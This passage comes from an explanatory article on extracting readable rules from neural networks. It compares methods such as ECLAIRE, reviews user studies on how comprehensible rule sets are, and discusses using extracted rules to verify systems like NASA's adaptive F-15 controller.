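6. Put the rules from all layers into one set, with voting to settle conflicts and a default rule.

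If step 4 finds 10 replacements for one of a layer's two rules and 12 for the other, ECLAIRE adds 22 rules to the set. In DeepRED or REM-D, a single rule whose two conditions had 10 and 12 replacements would become 120 rules. ECLAIRE also rewrites each hidden layer's rules directly in terms of the inputs, so no later merge can multiply them, and errors in one replacement do not carry over into the next.

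C5.0 takes time proportional to at most N²m for N examples with m features. ECLAIRE runs it once for each layer and again for each rule found there, of which there can be at most N. With d hidden layers, the total running time is therefore proportional to at most dN³m. Doubling the number of layers doubles this bound, but doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. The number of rules is at most dN², because each layer has at most N rules and each rule has at most N replacements.

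ECLAIRE still adds some redundancy of its own. Every hidden layer contributes a separate attempt to predict the same output, so the attempts overlap. (In one experiment, sampling every third layer halved the rule set at little cost in fidelity.)

### The comparison

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the three methods on six tasks:

- an artificial XOR problem with 1,000 examples and ten inputs between 0 and 1, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs is above 0.5
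- two breast-cancer classifications from the activity of about 1,000 genes
- MAGIC, which separates gamma rays from background radiation (19,020 examples)
- MiniBooNE, which picks out electron neutrinos (130,065 examples)
- recognising the 26 capital letters (20,000 examples)

They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. The networks had two to five hidden layers, and the team stopped any run that took more than six hours. Their version of DeepRED used C5.0 and performs better than the original. They tried several settings for each method and reported the one with the best test results, which probably makes all the scores slightly too high.

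The table shows the mean number of rules over the five folds, with the standard deviation, and the mean fidelity. The last column gives the results for C5.0 when it learned only from the inputs and the network's outputs.

| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | C5.0 on network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR: rules | 9,150 ± 16,010 | 3,337 ± 6,281 | 87 ± 16 | 1 ± 0 |
| XOR: fidelity | 88.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 53.0% |
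| MAGIC: rules | 5,143 ± 9,799 | 3,617 ± 6,748 | 396 ± 75 | 58 ± 4 |
| MAGIC: fidelity | 81.0% | 81.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| MiniBooNE: rules | 263 ± 298 | 1,183 ± 1,417 | 1,485 ± 132 | 151 ± 8 |
| MiniBooNE: fidelity | 86.4% | 87.3% | 94.6% | 94.1% |

XOR is the clearest case of avoidable size because the true rules are known:

- IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN 1
- IF x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 > 0.5 THEN 1

With a default of 0, these two rules are always right. The networks were right on 96.6% of test examples, so the rules would agree with them 96.6% of the time, a higher fidelity than any of the three methods achieved. Most of ECLAIRE's 87 rules and DeepRED's 9,150 were therefore avoidable.

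The number of rules varies greatly between folds for DeepRED and REM-D. A mean of 9,150 with a standard deviation of 16,010 is possible only if one of the five folds produced more than 31,000 rules and the other four averaged fewer than 3,600. Shams and colleagues had noticed the same problem and reported medians for REM-D on the two breast-cancer tasks, which were 137 and 103 rules. The later comparison found a mean of 1,573 rules on the second task.

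Shams and colleagues suspected that some trained networks are easier to interpret than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead attributed the variation to the multiplication of rules, because decision trees change a lot with small changes in the training data. If each of the three trees in the earlier example returned two more rules, the first merge would give 6 × 7 × 8 = 336 rules instead of 120. With three replacements per condition at the next layer instead of two, the total would be 244,944 instead of 7,680. The second explanation seems more convincing, since ECLAIRE's rule counts were far more stable on the same tasks. If the networks were the cause, its counts should have varied widely too.

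On MiniBooNE, an apparent exception, DeepRED and REM-D returned fewer rules than ECLAIRE because their trees were kept small. With ordinary settings both methods ran past the six-hour limit, so the researchers raised the minimum number of examples C5.0 needs before it may split a group. They set it to 3% of the training examples for DeepRED and 2.5% for REM-D, against 0.08% for ECLAIRE. Such coarse trees miss much of what the network does, and their fidelity was seven to eight percentage points below ECLAIRE's. C5.0 reached 94.1% with only 151 rules, so even DeepRED's 263 rules were too many for the fidelity they achieved.

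A very large rule set can still describe almost none of the network's behavior. On letter recognition, DeepRED returned 16,203 rules with a fidelity of 4.1%, about what random guessing among 26 letters would achieve.

### Learning rules without the hidden layers

Except on XOR, C5.0 found far fewer rules than any of the three decompositional methods, and its fidelity was usually close to ECLAIRE's. On MAGIC, ECLAIRE's fidelity was two percentage points higher than C5.0's, with 338 more rules. On MiniBooNE, it was half a point higher, with over 1,300 more rules. It's unclear whether the last point or two of fidelity requires so many rules or a better learner could reach it with fewer.

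C5.0 can also learn directly from the correct labels, without a network. Trained this way, it produced 33 rules with 81.6% accuracy on MAGIC, where ECLAIRE's rules reached 84.6%, and 114 rules with 91.7% accuracy on MiniBooNE, where ECLAIRE's reached 91.4%. A user who wants a readable classifier but doesn't need to explain the network might reasonably use C5.0's rules instead.

The choice of tree learner can matter more than access to the hidden layers. On letter recognition, C5.0 reached 60.3% fidelity with 468 rules, while ECLAIRE, which uses the hidden layers, reached 55.7% with 1,219. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then replaced C5.0 with CART, another tree learner. CART trained on the network's answers reached 85.2% with 1,094 rules, and ECLAIRE with CART reached 85.3% with 3,706. ECLAIRE did clearly better than CART alone only when it also learned a set of rules directly from the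 inputs, reaching 88.8% with 4,800 rules.

On XOR, C5.0 returned only a default. It builds trees greedily, always choosing the test that best separates the classes at that moment. About half of the examples belong to class 1 whether or not x1 is above 0.5, so splitting on x1 appears useless. The same is true of x2. Separating the classes requires both splits, and C5.0 never makes the first one. It also ran with an option that discards apparently unimportant inputs in advance, which may have contributed to the failure. Hidden units avoid this difficulty because they have already combined the two inputs.

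Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues considered XOR a challenge for pedagogical methods in general, but later results suggest that the weakness lies in C5.0. Trieu and Son used another software package to train an ordinary decision tree on the correct labels of the same kind of data, and it reached 84.4% accuracy. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) used a learner that evaluates whole rules instead of one split at a time. From the network's inputs and outputs alone, it recovered almost exactly the thresholds that define the problem, and the hidden layers contributed nothing further.

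But ignoring the hidden layers does not always work. When Trieu and Son made the answer depend on three inputs instead of two, the ordinary tree fell to 52.3%, while their rules, which use the hidden layers, reached 80.7% to 83.4%.

### Exact rules for ReLU networks

The methods so far learn approximate rules from examples, but exact rules exist for one common kind of network, which is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. When the set of positive units is fixed, the network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs. All the inputs that make the same units positive form a linear region, which has flat sides. One rule per region therefore describes the network exactly. Each rule's antecedent lists the inequalities that bound the region, and its output is the region's weighted sum.

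The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has one input x between 0 and 1. Its first layer has four units that compute 4x, 8x − 2, 8x − 4 and 8x − 6, with negative values replaced by 0. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second and fourth gives a zigzag of four straight pieces, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 twice. A second layer of the same kind repeats the zigzag within each piece, which makes 16 pieces, and L layers make 4^L.

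Five such layers have only 20 units but produce 1,024 regions. The output rises above 0.5 in 512 separate intervals, and an ordinary rule for "output above 0.5" can cover only one of them, so the rule set needs 512 rules. With ten layers and 40 units, it needs 524,288.

Depth affects the number of regions more than the number of units does. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives a lower bound on the maximum number of regions a network can have. For two inputs and three layers of eight units, this bound is 9,472, whereas a single layer with the same inputs and 24 units can have at most 301.

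These figures are for specially chosen weights. Each layer can only subdivide the regions that earlier layers made. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that the number of regions grows exponentially if every layer cuts every existing region into at least C pieces, since a network with k layers then has at least C^k regions. This condition is hard to meet because the boundary that a unit adds may cross only a few regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. Its experiments suggest that the number also stays far below the exponential maximum after training.

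Even so, a network with many inputs can have far too many regions to list. The MAGIC network in the comparison above used ReLUs, with ten inputs and 64 units in its first layer. By the 2014 formula, that layer alone can divide the input space into about 184 billion regions. A classifier may need far fewer rules than that, because neighbouring regions often lead to the same class and can share a rule, and most regions contain no data. C5.0 matched the network's answers on 85.4% of test examples with 58 rules, although nobody has worked out how many it would take to reach 100%.

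### Later extractors

The results for DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE date from 2016 to 2021, and researchers have since reported much smaller rule sets with newer methods. Hemker and colleagues kept ECLAIRE's general plan but replaced C5.0 with column generation, an optimisation technique that searches a huge space of possible rules without listing them all. The user can set a penalty for each rule and each condition, so the method keeps a rule only if its benefit outweighs the penalty. The method first learns rules from the inputs and the network's outputs. It then uses each hidden layer to predict where those rules go wrong, and adds a correction only if it raises fidelity. The resulting rule sets had over 80% fewer conditions than those of earlier decompositional methods, and fidelity was one to two percentage points higher.

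*CORTEX* (2025) describes a tree-based method that averaged 12 rules with four conditions each on a credit data set. An older pedagogical method, RxREN, produced even fewer rules on the same data set. These counts can't be compared directly with those in the table, which come from different data sets, but both rule sets are short enough for a person to read in full.

Trieu and Son, whose 2026 system leaves the layers unmerged, repeated the XOR comparison on networks with a single hidden layer. Their rules were right on 92.6% to 94% of test examples and beat DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE on all five network designs they tried. ECLAIRE's accuracy on one of these designs ranged from about 65% in one fold to 99.5% in another, so the quality of its rules evidently can vary even if their number is stable.

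Large networks also remain a problem. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) argues that DeepRED, ECLAIRE and CGXplain typically work only for very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes. This explanation does not apply to ECLAIRE, whose running time has a polynomial upper bound. The complaint about network size is still fair in practice, since the largest network in ECLAIRE's tests had only 248 hidden units, and extracting its rules took about 49 minutes on a laptop.

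## How much of a rule set people can follow

In experiments, people took longer to use larger rule sets but still answered most simple questions correctly. However, the largest rule sets and trees in these experiments had only about ten rules, whereas extraction often returns hundreds or thousands.

### Applying, checking and grasping rules

The number of rules matters more for some tasks than for others. To apply a rule set to one loan applicant, a reader looks for a rule whose conditions the applicant meets. More rules make the search longer, but the reader can dismiss a rule as soon as one condition fails, and software can do the whole search instantly.

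To check a single rule, a person asks whether it makes sense, for example as a lending policy. If the rule always does what its text suggests, checking it takes no longer in a set of 1,000 rules than in a set of ten.

Understanding what the whole set does is much harder. A reader has to check every approval rule to be sure that nobody with debts over $50,000 can get a loan. Finding out whether a higher income can ever turn an approval into a refusal also requires comparing rules with each other, and 10 rules make 45 pairs, 50 make 1,225, and 1,000 make 499,500.

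Overlapping rules make the easier tasks harder too. Suppose an applicant meets one rule for approval, with a coefficient of 0.6, and two rules for refusal, with coefficients of 0.4 each. If the coefficients for each outcome are added up, refusal wins by 0.8 to 0.6, although the approval rule reads as if it guaranteed a loan. To check that rule, the reader has to know which other rules apply to the same people.

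An ordered list avoids voting by using the first rule that applies:

1. IF debt ≥ $50,000 THEN refuse
2. IF income ≥ $80,000 THEN approve
3. IF years in job < 2 THEN refuse
4. ELSE approve

Rule 3 seems to refuse everyone who is new to their job, but rule 2 has already approved the high earners among them. Rule 4 has no conditions, yet it applies only to people with debts under $50,000, incomes under $80,000 and at least two years in their job. In an ordered list, the fiftieth rule depends on the 49 before it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from an ordered list.

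### Tables, trees and rules

The layout of a model can also make it easier or harder to use. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules and oblique rules. A decision table is a grid of combinations of conditions, and in the kind they tested, exactly one entry applies to each case. Business students with no experience of any of these formats had to classify a case, verify a statement about a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent.

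The students were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and afterwards they voted tables the easiest to use. They tended to be less accurate, less confident and slower with larger models, though this was less clear in some parts of the experiment.

The advantage of tables may not hold for large models. A full table for ten yes/no inputs has 1,024 entries and is readable only if most of them can be merged.

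### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote rule sets by hand and presented them as a computer's knowledge of what individual aliens like to eat, or which medicines suit them, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each participant saw facts about an alien, a recommendation and the rules, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the facts and rules. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 452 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over a question.

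Lage and several of the same researchers then ran a larger version with 900 recruits, of whom 367 remained in the analysis. They added a task in which participants had to produce a recommendation themselves, and another in which they had to decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation suited it.

Both teams varied the number of lines from two to ten. They also introduced up to five new concepts, such as "windy" for an alien that is "checking the news or coughing". Some rule sets defined each concept on its own line, while others spelled out its definition wherever it was needed. Another experiment varied how often the same condition appeared. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the average response time, counting only correct answers.

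| Change to the rule set | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Both effects of new concepts were statistically significant in all four cases. The effect of extra lines was significant in three, and repetition mattered significantly only for the 2018 recipes. (The text of the 2019 paper names recipes as the domain where extra lines had a significant effect, but its p-values point to medicines.)

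Going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the first study and only eight or nine in the second. This may be because each condition always appeared three times in the second study, so readers could skip most of the extra lines. The interface also highlighted conditions in colour, which made skipping easier.

Defining concepts separately didn't help people in Lage and colleagues' experiments, though the researchers had expected it to. This matters for systems that leave a network's layers unmerged, such as Trieu and Son's, because every hidden unit in their rules is a new concept. But writing out a concept in these experiments only made some lines longer, whereas merging a network's layers can turn 76 rules into 7,680. Avoiding that increase would be worth a few extra seconds per concept. Meaningful names may also help. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and others in which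 intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes made rules quicker to apply.

Accuracy changed much less than response time. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In the 2018 study, accuracy fell as lines were added, and the drop was statistically significant for medicines, although Narayanan and colleagues describe the effects on accuracy as small. They present their accuracy figures as coming from a logistic regression, but the p-values make more sense if the figures are changes in the share of correct answers. If so, going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points, which is a large drop. New concepts seemed to raise accuracy in the same study, perhaps because they made people slow down and think.

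Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficult rules mostly led to longer response times. In their pilot studies, time pressure made participants much less accurate. Someone with an afternoon to review 1,000 rules is also under time pressure, so their accuracy may suffer too.

The kind of question affected people's performance more than the number of lines did. In the 2019 experiment on size, deciding whether a change in the facts would change the recommendation took 14 to 21 seconds longer than producing a recommendation. The odds of a correct answer were also about a quarter as high with medicines and less than a fifth as high with recipes. People who could work out what a rule set recommends for one alien often couldn't tell what would change if the alien were slightly different, even with ten lines or fewer.

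### Questions about a whole tree

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) came closer to testing whether people understand a whole model. Its 69 respondents were researchers, staff and students in computing, and 52 of them completed all the tasks. They answered questions about decision trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and fish. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves (end points), each corresponding to one rule.

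| Task | Correct answers | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain what would have to change for the animal to fall into another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover an unusual property of some members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The discovery task required respondents to scan most or all of the tree, for example to find that a few birds cannot fly. Data mining experts got 89% of these questions right and students 64%, although the two groups did equally well at checking statements. The trees for this task had at most 11 leaves, and their rules never overlapped, so a typical extracted rule set would be harder.

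Adding leaves made people slower and made the questions seem harder, at least when the questions weren't trivial. It had no clear effect on accuracy. The depth of the answer in the tree mattered most. For classification, greater depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves mattered less for classification than for discovery, because a person classifying an example follows only one path, while most of the tree is relevant to discovery.

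Respondents had more trouble with negation than with any of these, taking longer and making more mistakes when a statement contained a "not". Ordered lists may therefore be harder to follow than their length suggests, because each rule after the first applies only if the earlier rules do not.

### Plausible rules and understandable rules

Some people prefer longer explanations. Kononenko (1993) reported that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a display showing how every attribute counted for or against a diagnosis. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare pairs of models. The students rated larger models as easier to understand when the subject was labour contracts, which they were expected to know something about, but preferred smaller models when the subject was contact lenses.

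A series of crowdsourcing experiments examined this preference more closely, collecting nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 participants. The first experiment used 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, traffic deaths, the quality of life in cities, and films. Each pair contained a short rule and a longer one that was about equally general, and participants chose the more plausible. They tended to prefer the longer rule for mushrooms and cities, while length made no significant difference for traffic deaths and films.

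Part of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". Adding a condition with AND can only reduce the number of cases a rule covers, but in everyday language "and" can also combine groups. When the researchers excluded people who misunderstood it, the preference was no longer significant for cities but remained for mushrooms.

These results don't contradict the experiments on response time, because finding a rule plausible is different from understanding it. People understand a rule if they can apply it correctly to new cases, and they find it plausible if they are inclined to accept it. The rule "IF the applicant's house number is odd THEN refuse" is easy to understand but implausible. If a network does refuse loans that way, an auditor needs to see this rule, and a longer, more convincing one could hide the problem. The crowdsourcing experiments compared single rules that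 had different numbers of conditions, so they didn't test whether people can cope with more rules.

### Beyond counting rules

Piltaver and colleagues build on a 2014 position paper by Freitas, who objected to using size as the only measure of comprehensibility. Size does not measure whether the conditions fit what the reader already knows, and scoring by size favours models that are too simple to be useful. For example, a rule set with only the default "refuse" gets the best possible score.

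For small trees, though, the number of leaves predicts surprisingly well how difficult people find them. When Piltaver and colleagues asked respondents to rate the difficulty of 11 trees for classifying animals, the ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. A more elaborate measure that the researchers devised, which gives more weight to the paths that most animals follow, had a correlation of 0.94. Freitas's objection is stronger when someone wants to understand a single decision, because then the length of one path matters more than the size of the tree.

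*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a measure called CREP (Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability). It multiplies the number of conditions in each rule by the share of training cases the rule covers, then adds up the results. In an ordered list, each rule's count also includes the conditions of all earlier rules.

An ordered list might have three rules with two conditions each, followed by an ELSE. If the rules cover 40%, 30% and 20% of cases and the ELSE covers the remaining 10%, the list's CREP is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.8. A tree with eight leaves and three conditions on every path has a CREP of 3. The tree has twice as many rules as the list, counting the ELSE, but a better score because each case involves only three conditions.

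The paper compared five methods on ten data sets. RuleCOSI+, which condenses a collection of decision trees into an ordered list, produced the fewest rules on many of the data sets, but its CREP tended to be higher than the other methods'. Re-RX with J48graft, which extracts rules from a neural network, had a much lower CREP on average, although it produced slightly more rules than most of the others.

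CREP probably overstates the work of reading an ordered list, since a reader can dismiss an earlier rule as soon as one of its conditions fails. It also doesn't account for the size of the whole set. Three attributes with ten possible values each can produce 1,000 rules with three conditions per rule, and that set has a CREP of 3, the same as the eight-leaf tree. The paper's case that CREP measures interpretability rests on two example rule sets, which the researchers judged themselves and did not test on other readers.

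### From ten rules to thousands

In the user studies that report model size, the largest models had ten lines or 11 leaves. A line in the alien experiments could contain OR, so ten lines might amount to 20 or 30 ordinary rules. Piltaver and colleagues did not see their limit as a drawback, because people rarely use large trees in practice. That is reasonable for models designed to be read, but not for extracted rule sets like ECLAIRE's on the MAGIC task, which averaged 396 rules.

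If every extra line continued to add between 1.0 and 3.8 seconds, answering one question about one case would take roughly 6 to 24 minutes longer with 396 rules than with ten. This estimate is unreliable, since people might learn to search more efficiently or get tired and give up. It is also unclear whether their answers would stay as accurate. Nobody in these experiments had to find one faulty rule among several hundred, or describe what several hundred rules do as a whole.

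Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who developed ECLAIRE, remark that sets of fewer than 50 rules are easy to inspect. This is plausible if inspecting a set means reading each rule once, since 50 rules at ten seconds each take just over eight minutes. Extrapolating as before, applying 50 rules to one case would take about 40 to 150 seconds longer than applying ten, which is tedious but possible, though 50 rules are about five times as many as these studies tested. If "easy to inspect" means that readers will understand what the set does, the evidence is against this, since Piltaver's respondents got more than a quarter of the discovery questions wrong with trees of at most 11 leaves.

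## What an unreadable rule set means for verification

In the early 2000s, NASA funded research into whether extracted rules could help certify a neural network that adapts an aircraft's controls in flight. Certification depends on verification, which means showing that a system meets its requirements, ideally for every input it could receive. The researchers extracted one kind of rule that people could read but that often didn't match the network's behavior, and another that always matched it but was hard to read.

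### The F-15 network

The network was part of the Intelligent Flight Control project, which aimed to keep an aircraft controllable after a failure such as a jammed actuator. NASA ran the project with Boeing, West Virginia University and the Institute for Scientific Research, and they tested the system on a modified F-15. The controls relied on estimates of how strongly the aircraft responds to changes such as a steeper angle to the airflow. According to SpaceNews, one network supplied estimates learned before the flight, an algorithm measured the actual values in flight, and another network learned the differences between the two.

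The network that kept learning was the difficult one to verify because it could change after engineers had checked it. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues wrote in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that adaptive control systems must be "proven to be highly safe and reliable" before anyone uses them in safety-critical roles. A NASA fact sheet therefore listed new verification procedures among the project's objectives, alongside flying the software.

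The learning network was a dynamic cell structure, which works differently from the layered networks in the earlier sections. Each neuron is a point in the input space, and each input belongs to the neuron nearest to it. The inputs that belong to one neuron form its cell. For every new input, the network does the following:

1. It finds the nearest neuron and the second nearest.
2. It sets the connection between those two to full strength and weakens other connections, dropping any that become too weak.
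3. It moves the nearest neuron, and the neurons connected to it, towards the input.

The network can also add neurons as it learns, which creates new cells.

### A readable extractor and an exact one

In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias turn each cell into one rule. Their algorithm collects the training examples that fall into a cell and records the smallest and largest value of each input variable. These ranges become the rule's antecedent, so the rule covers the smallest box that contains the cell's data.

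The first test used the standard Iris data, which has 150 flowers from three species and four measurements per flower. In five-fold cross-validation, the rules and the network agreed on 82% of test flowers and disagreed on about 27 of the 150. The mismatch is not surprising, because boxes cannot exactly match the cells' slanted borders. A new flower can fall between the boxes or into two at once. Elsarrar (2019), in *Rule Extraction and Insertion to Improve the Performance*, notes that the boxes sometimes overlap or extend into a neighbouring cell.

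The other extractor describes the cells exactly. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and two of its neurons are at (1, 1) and (3, 2). An input is closer to the neuron at (1, 1) if 4x + 2y < 11, so this inequality describes the border between the two neurons' cells. A cell may need one such inequality for each of the other neurons. With 12 neurons and four inputs, a cell can need 11 inequalities of four terms each, whereas the box needs only four ranges. Elsarrar writes that the exact rules agree with the network 100% of the time but are "not easily understood by a human". They can still run on a computer in place of the network.

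Each neuron still has only one rule here, so counting rules would not reveal the problem. Darrah and colleagues had warned that exact descriptions of the cells might become "overly complicated and no more understandable" than the network's own weights.

### What reviewers could do with the flight rules

Darrah and colleagues then trained dynamic cell structures on data from an F-15 simulator and extracted rules with the readable method. Here is one of the rules, with rounded numbers:

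IF Mach number is 0.739 to 0.774 AND altitude is 20,271 to 21,234 AND angle of attack is 2.15 to 2.46 AND sideslip is −0.079 to 0.004 THEN cma is 0.346 to 0.409 AND cmdc is −0.003 to 0.003 AND cmds is 0 AND cmq is 0

The four outputs describe what makes the aircraft's nose pitch up or down. For instance, cma describes the effect of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

The reviewers compared the rules with the project's requirements specification and the document defining the interfaces between its parts. Among other things, they checked whether the ranges in the antecedents stayed within the permitted input ranges. Mach number and altitude should never be zero in this system, so a rule whose range includes zero would be suspicious. It could mean that someone had started the network with its first two neurons at zero, which can distort the cells.

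Reviewers could also look for sudden jumps between neighbouring rules, since the estimates should change smoothly as the aircraft speeds up or climbs. In the three rules that Darrah and colleagues print, the ranges for cma are 0.346–0.409, 0.406–0.478 and 0.274–0.405. Each range overlaps or nearly touches the next, with no obvious jump. But the ranges are wide, and cma could still change abruptly within one.

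Darrah and colleagues describe several errors that such comparisons might reveal, but they don't report finding any in the network. The rules also describe the network only at the moment of extraction, so someone has to extract and check them again after the network has learned from another flight.

### The proposed software tool

Darrah and colleagues wanted to turn their method into a software tool for people who verify neural networks. NASA agreed to fund a feasibility study with Prologic, a small company in Fairmont, West Virginia, through a programme that pairs businesses with research institutions. The study was titled "A Formal Method for Verification and Validation of Neural Network High Assurance Systems". According to NASA, first-phase awards were worth up to $100,000, and successful companies could then apply for up to $600,000 for two more years of work.

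NASA (2005) announced 27 second-phase awards on March 29, 2005, but Prologic did not receive one. Ames Research Center, which oversaw the study, had three other projects in the first phase, and all three received second-phase funding. It's unclear whether Prologic applied, or whether it finished the tool with other funding.

The method remained in use in academic research. Elsarrar, whose dissertation Darrah supervised at West Virginia University, was still using a MATLAB version in 2019 to extract rules about forest fires.

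### Requirements, fidelity and coverage

Comparing rules with a specification shows whether the rules meet the requirements. To learn much about the network from this comparison, a verifier must also check whether the rules match the network and cover every input.

None of the three printed flight rules applies at Mach 0.75 and an altitude of 20,000. Another rule may cover that case, but a reader would have to search the rest of the set to find out. If no rule covers it, the network still produces an output that the rules don't describe.

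Gaps in coverage can also distort the scores. Elsarrar trained networks with different numbers of cells to predict forest fires. The best results came with 12 cells, where the network's accuracy was 73.5% and the rules' was 75.8%. The first figure is 50 correct answers out of 68, and the second is 50 out of 66. Elsarrar apparently scored the rules on two fewer cases, perhaps because no rule applied to them, and this alone would explain the rules' higher score.

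Fidelity matters most when someone wants to prove a safety property. Suppose a bank requires that its network never approve an applicant with debts of $50,000 or more. A program checks the extracted rules and proves that they never approve such an applicant. But the rules agree with the network on 95% of 10,000 past applicants.

The rules and the network disagree on the other 500 applicants. If 400 of the 10,000 applicants have debts of $50,000 or more, the network could approve all of them, and the proof about the rules would still be correct. In general, the network could break the requirement for at most a certain share of the inputs it covers, which is the share of all inputs on which the rules and the network disagree divided by the share that the requirement covers. The next table shows this upper limit.

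| Share of inputs the requirement concerns | At 95% fidelity | At 99% fidelity | At 99.9% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Safety requirements often concern rare situations, so they tend to belong in the lower rows. A rule set with 99.9% fidelity can still disagree with the network in every case of a situation that makes up one input in a thousand.

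The fidelity score is also uncertain. If the rules match the network on all 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the network would depart from the rules 3,000 times in a million decisions. Test inputs drawn from ordinary use may also contain few of the unusual cases that a verifier worries about.

Violations are easier to check against the network than proofs. If the program finds that the rules approve an applicant with debts of $60,000, the bank can run the same applicant through the network. If the network also approves the loan, the bank has found a real fault, whatever the fidelity of the rules.

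The bank could also run the rules and the network side by side and approve a loan only when both approve it. Every loan approved this way would meet any requirement the bank has proved for loans the rules approve. At 95% fidelity, the two would disagree on 5% of applicants, and staff would have to decide those cases.

### The fidelity–accuracy dilemma

Someone who extracts rules might want them to be as accurate and as faithful to the network as possible. These aims conflict whenever the network makes mistakes. If a network is right on 90% of cases, rules with perfect fidelity are also right on 90%. Rules that are right on 94% must disagree with the network on at least 4% of cases, so their fidelity cannot exceed 96%.

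Zhou named this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma in 2004. He argued that researchers should judge extracted rules by their accuracy if they are using the network to get a good set of rules, and by their fidelity if they want to understand the network.

A verifier usually belongs with the second group, since the network itself will fly the aircraft or decide on the loan. Suppose the network wrongly approves a few applicants with large debts, and the extraction algorithm discards these cases as noise. The rules become more accurate and, as written, meet the bank's requirement, but they no longer contain the fault the bank was looking for. Simplifying a rule set after extraction can have the same effect.

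Fidelity to the network stops mattering if the bank replaces the network with the rules. The rules then make the decisions, so anything proved about them holds for the system in use. The bank does have to worry about whether the rules are accurate enough to do the job.

### Proving a rule against the network

Extraction often produces far more rules than people can easily follow, but a computer can check a long list of them. In the 1990s Thrun developed validity interval analysis, a way to prove that a single rule holds for a network on every input the rule covers. It works by assuming that the rule is wrong and looking for a contradiction.

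An invented network has two inputs, x and y, which both range from 0 to 1. One hidden unit, h1, computes 10x − 5 and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Another, h2, does the same with 10y − 5. The network outputs 1 if 6h1 − 6h2 − 2 is greater than 0. The rule to check is IF x ≥ 0.8 AND y ≤ 0.3 THEN 1.

1. Assume that the rule is wrong for some input. That input lies in the rule's box, but its total at the output unit is 0 or less.
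2. Find the range of each hidden unit. When x is between 0.8 and 1, h1 is between 0.953 and 0.993. When y is between 0 and 0.3, h2 is between 0.007 and 0.119.
3. Find the lowest possible total. This is 6 × 0.953 − 6 × 0.119 − 2, or about 3.0.
4. Compare it with the assumption. The total cannot be both 0 or less and at least 3.0, so no such input exists and the rule is correct.

The proof covers infinitely many inputs with a few lines of arithmetic. It also works for the wider condition y ≤ 0.5, where the lowest total is about 0.7. It correctly fails for y ≤ 0.6, since the network outputs 0 when x is 0.8 and y is 0.6.

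In larger networks, one pass often doesn't settle whether the rule holds. Thrun's method then works backwards, using the assumption about the output to narrow the ranges of the hidden units, and those ranges to narrow the ranges of the inputs. It repeats both passes, calculating the limits by linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If a range becomes empty, the rule is proved. If the ranges stop shrinking first, the rule may be right or wrong.

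The method can fail to prove a correct rule because it handles each layer separately and passes on only a range of values for each unit. Suppose two hidden units can each reach 0.9, but never on the same input. The ranges don't record this, so the method may have to allow for an input that makes both reach 0.9.

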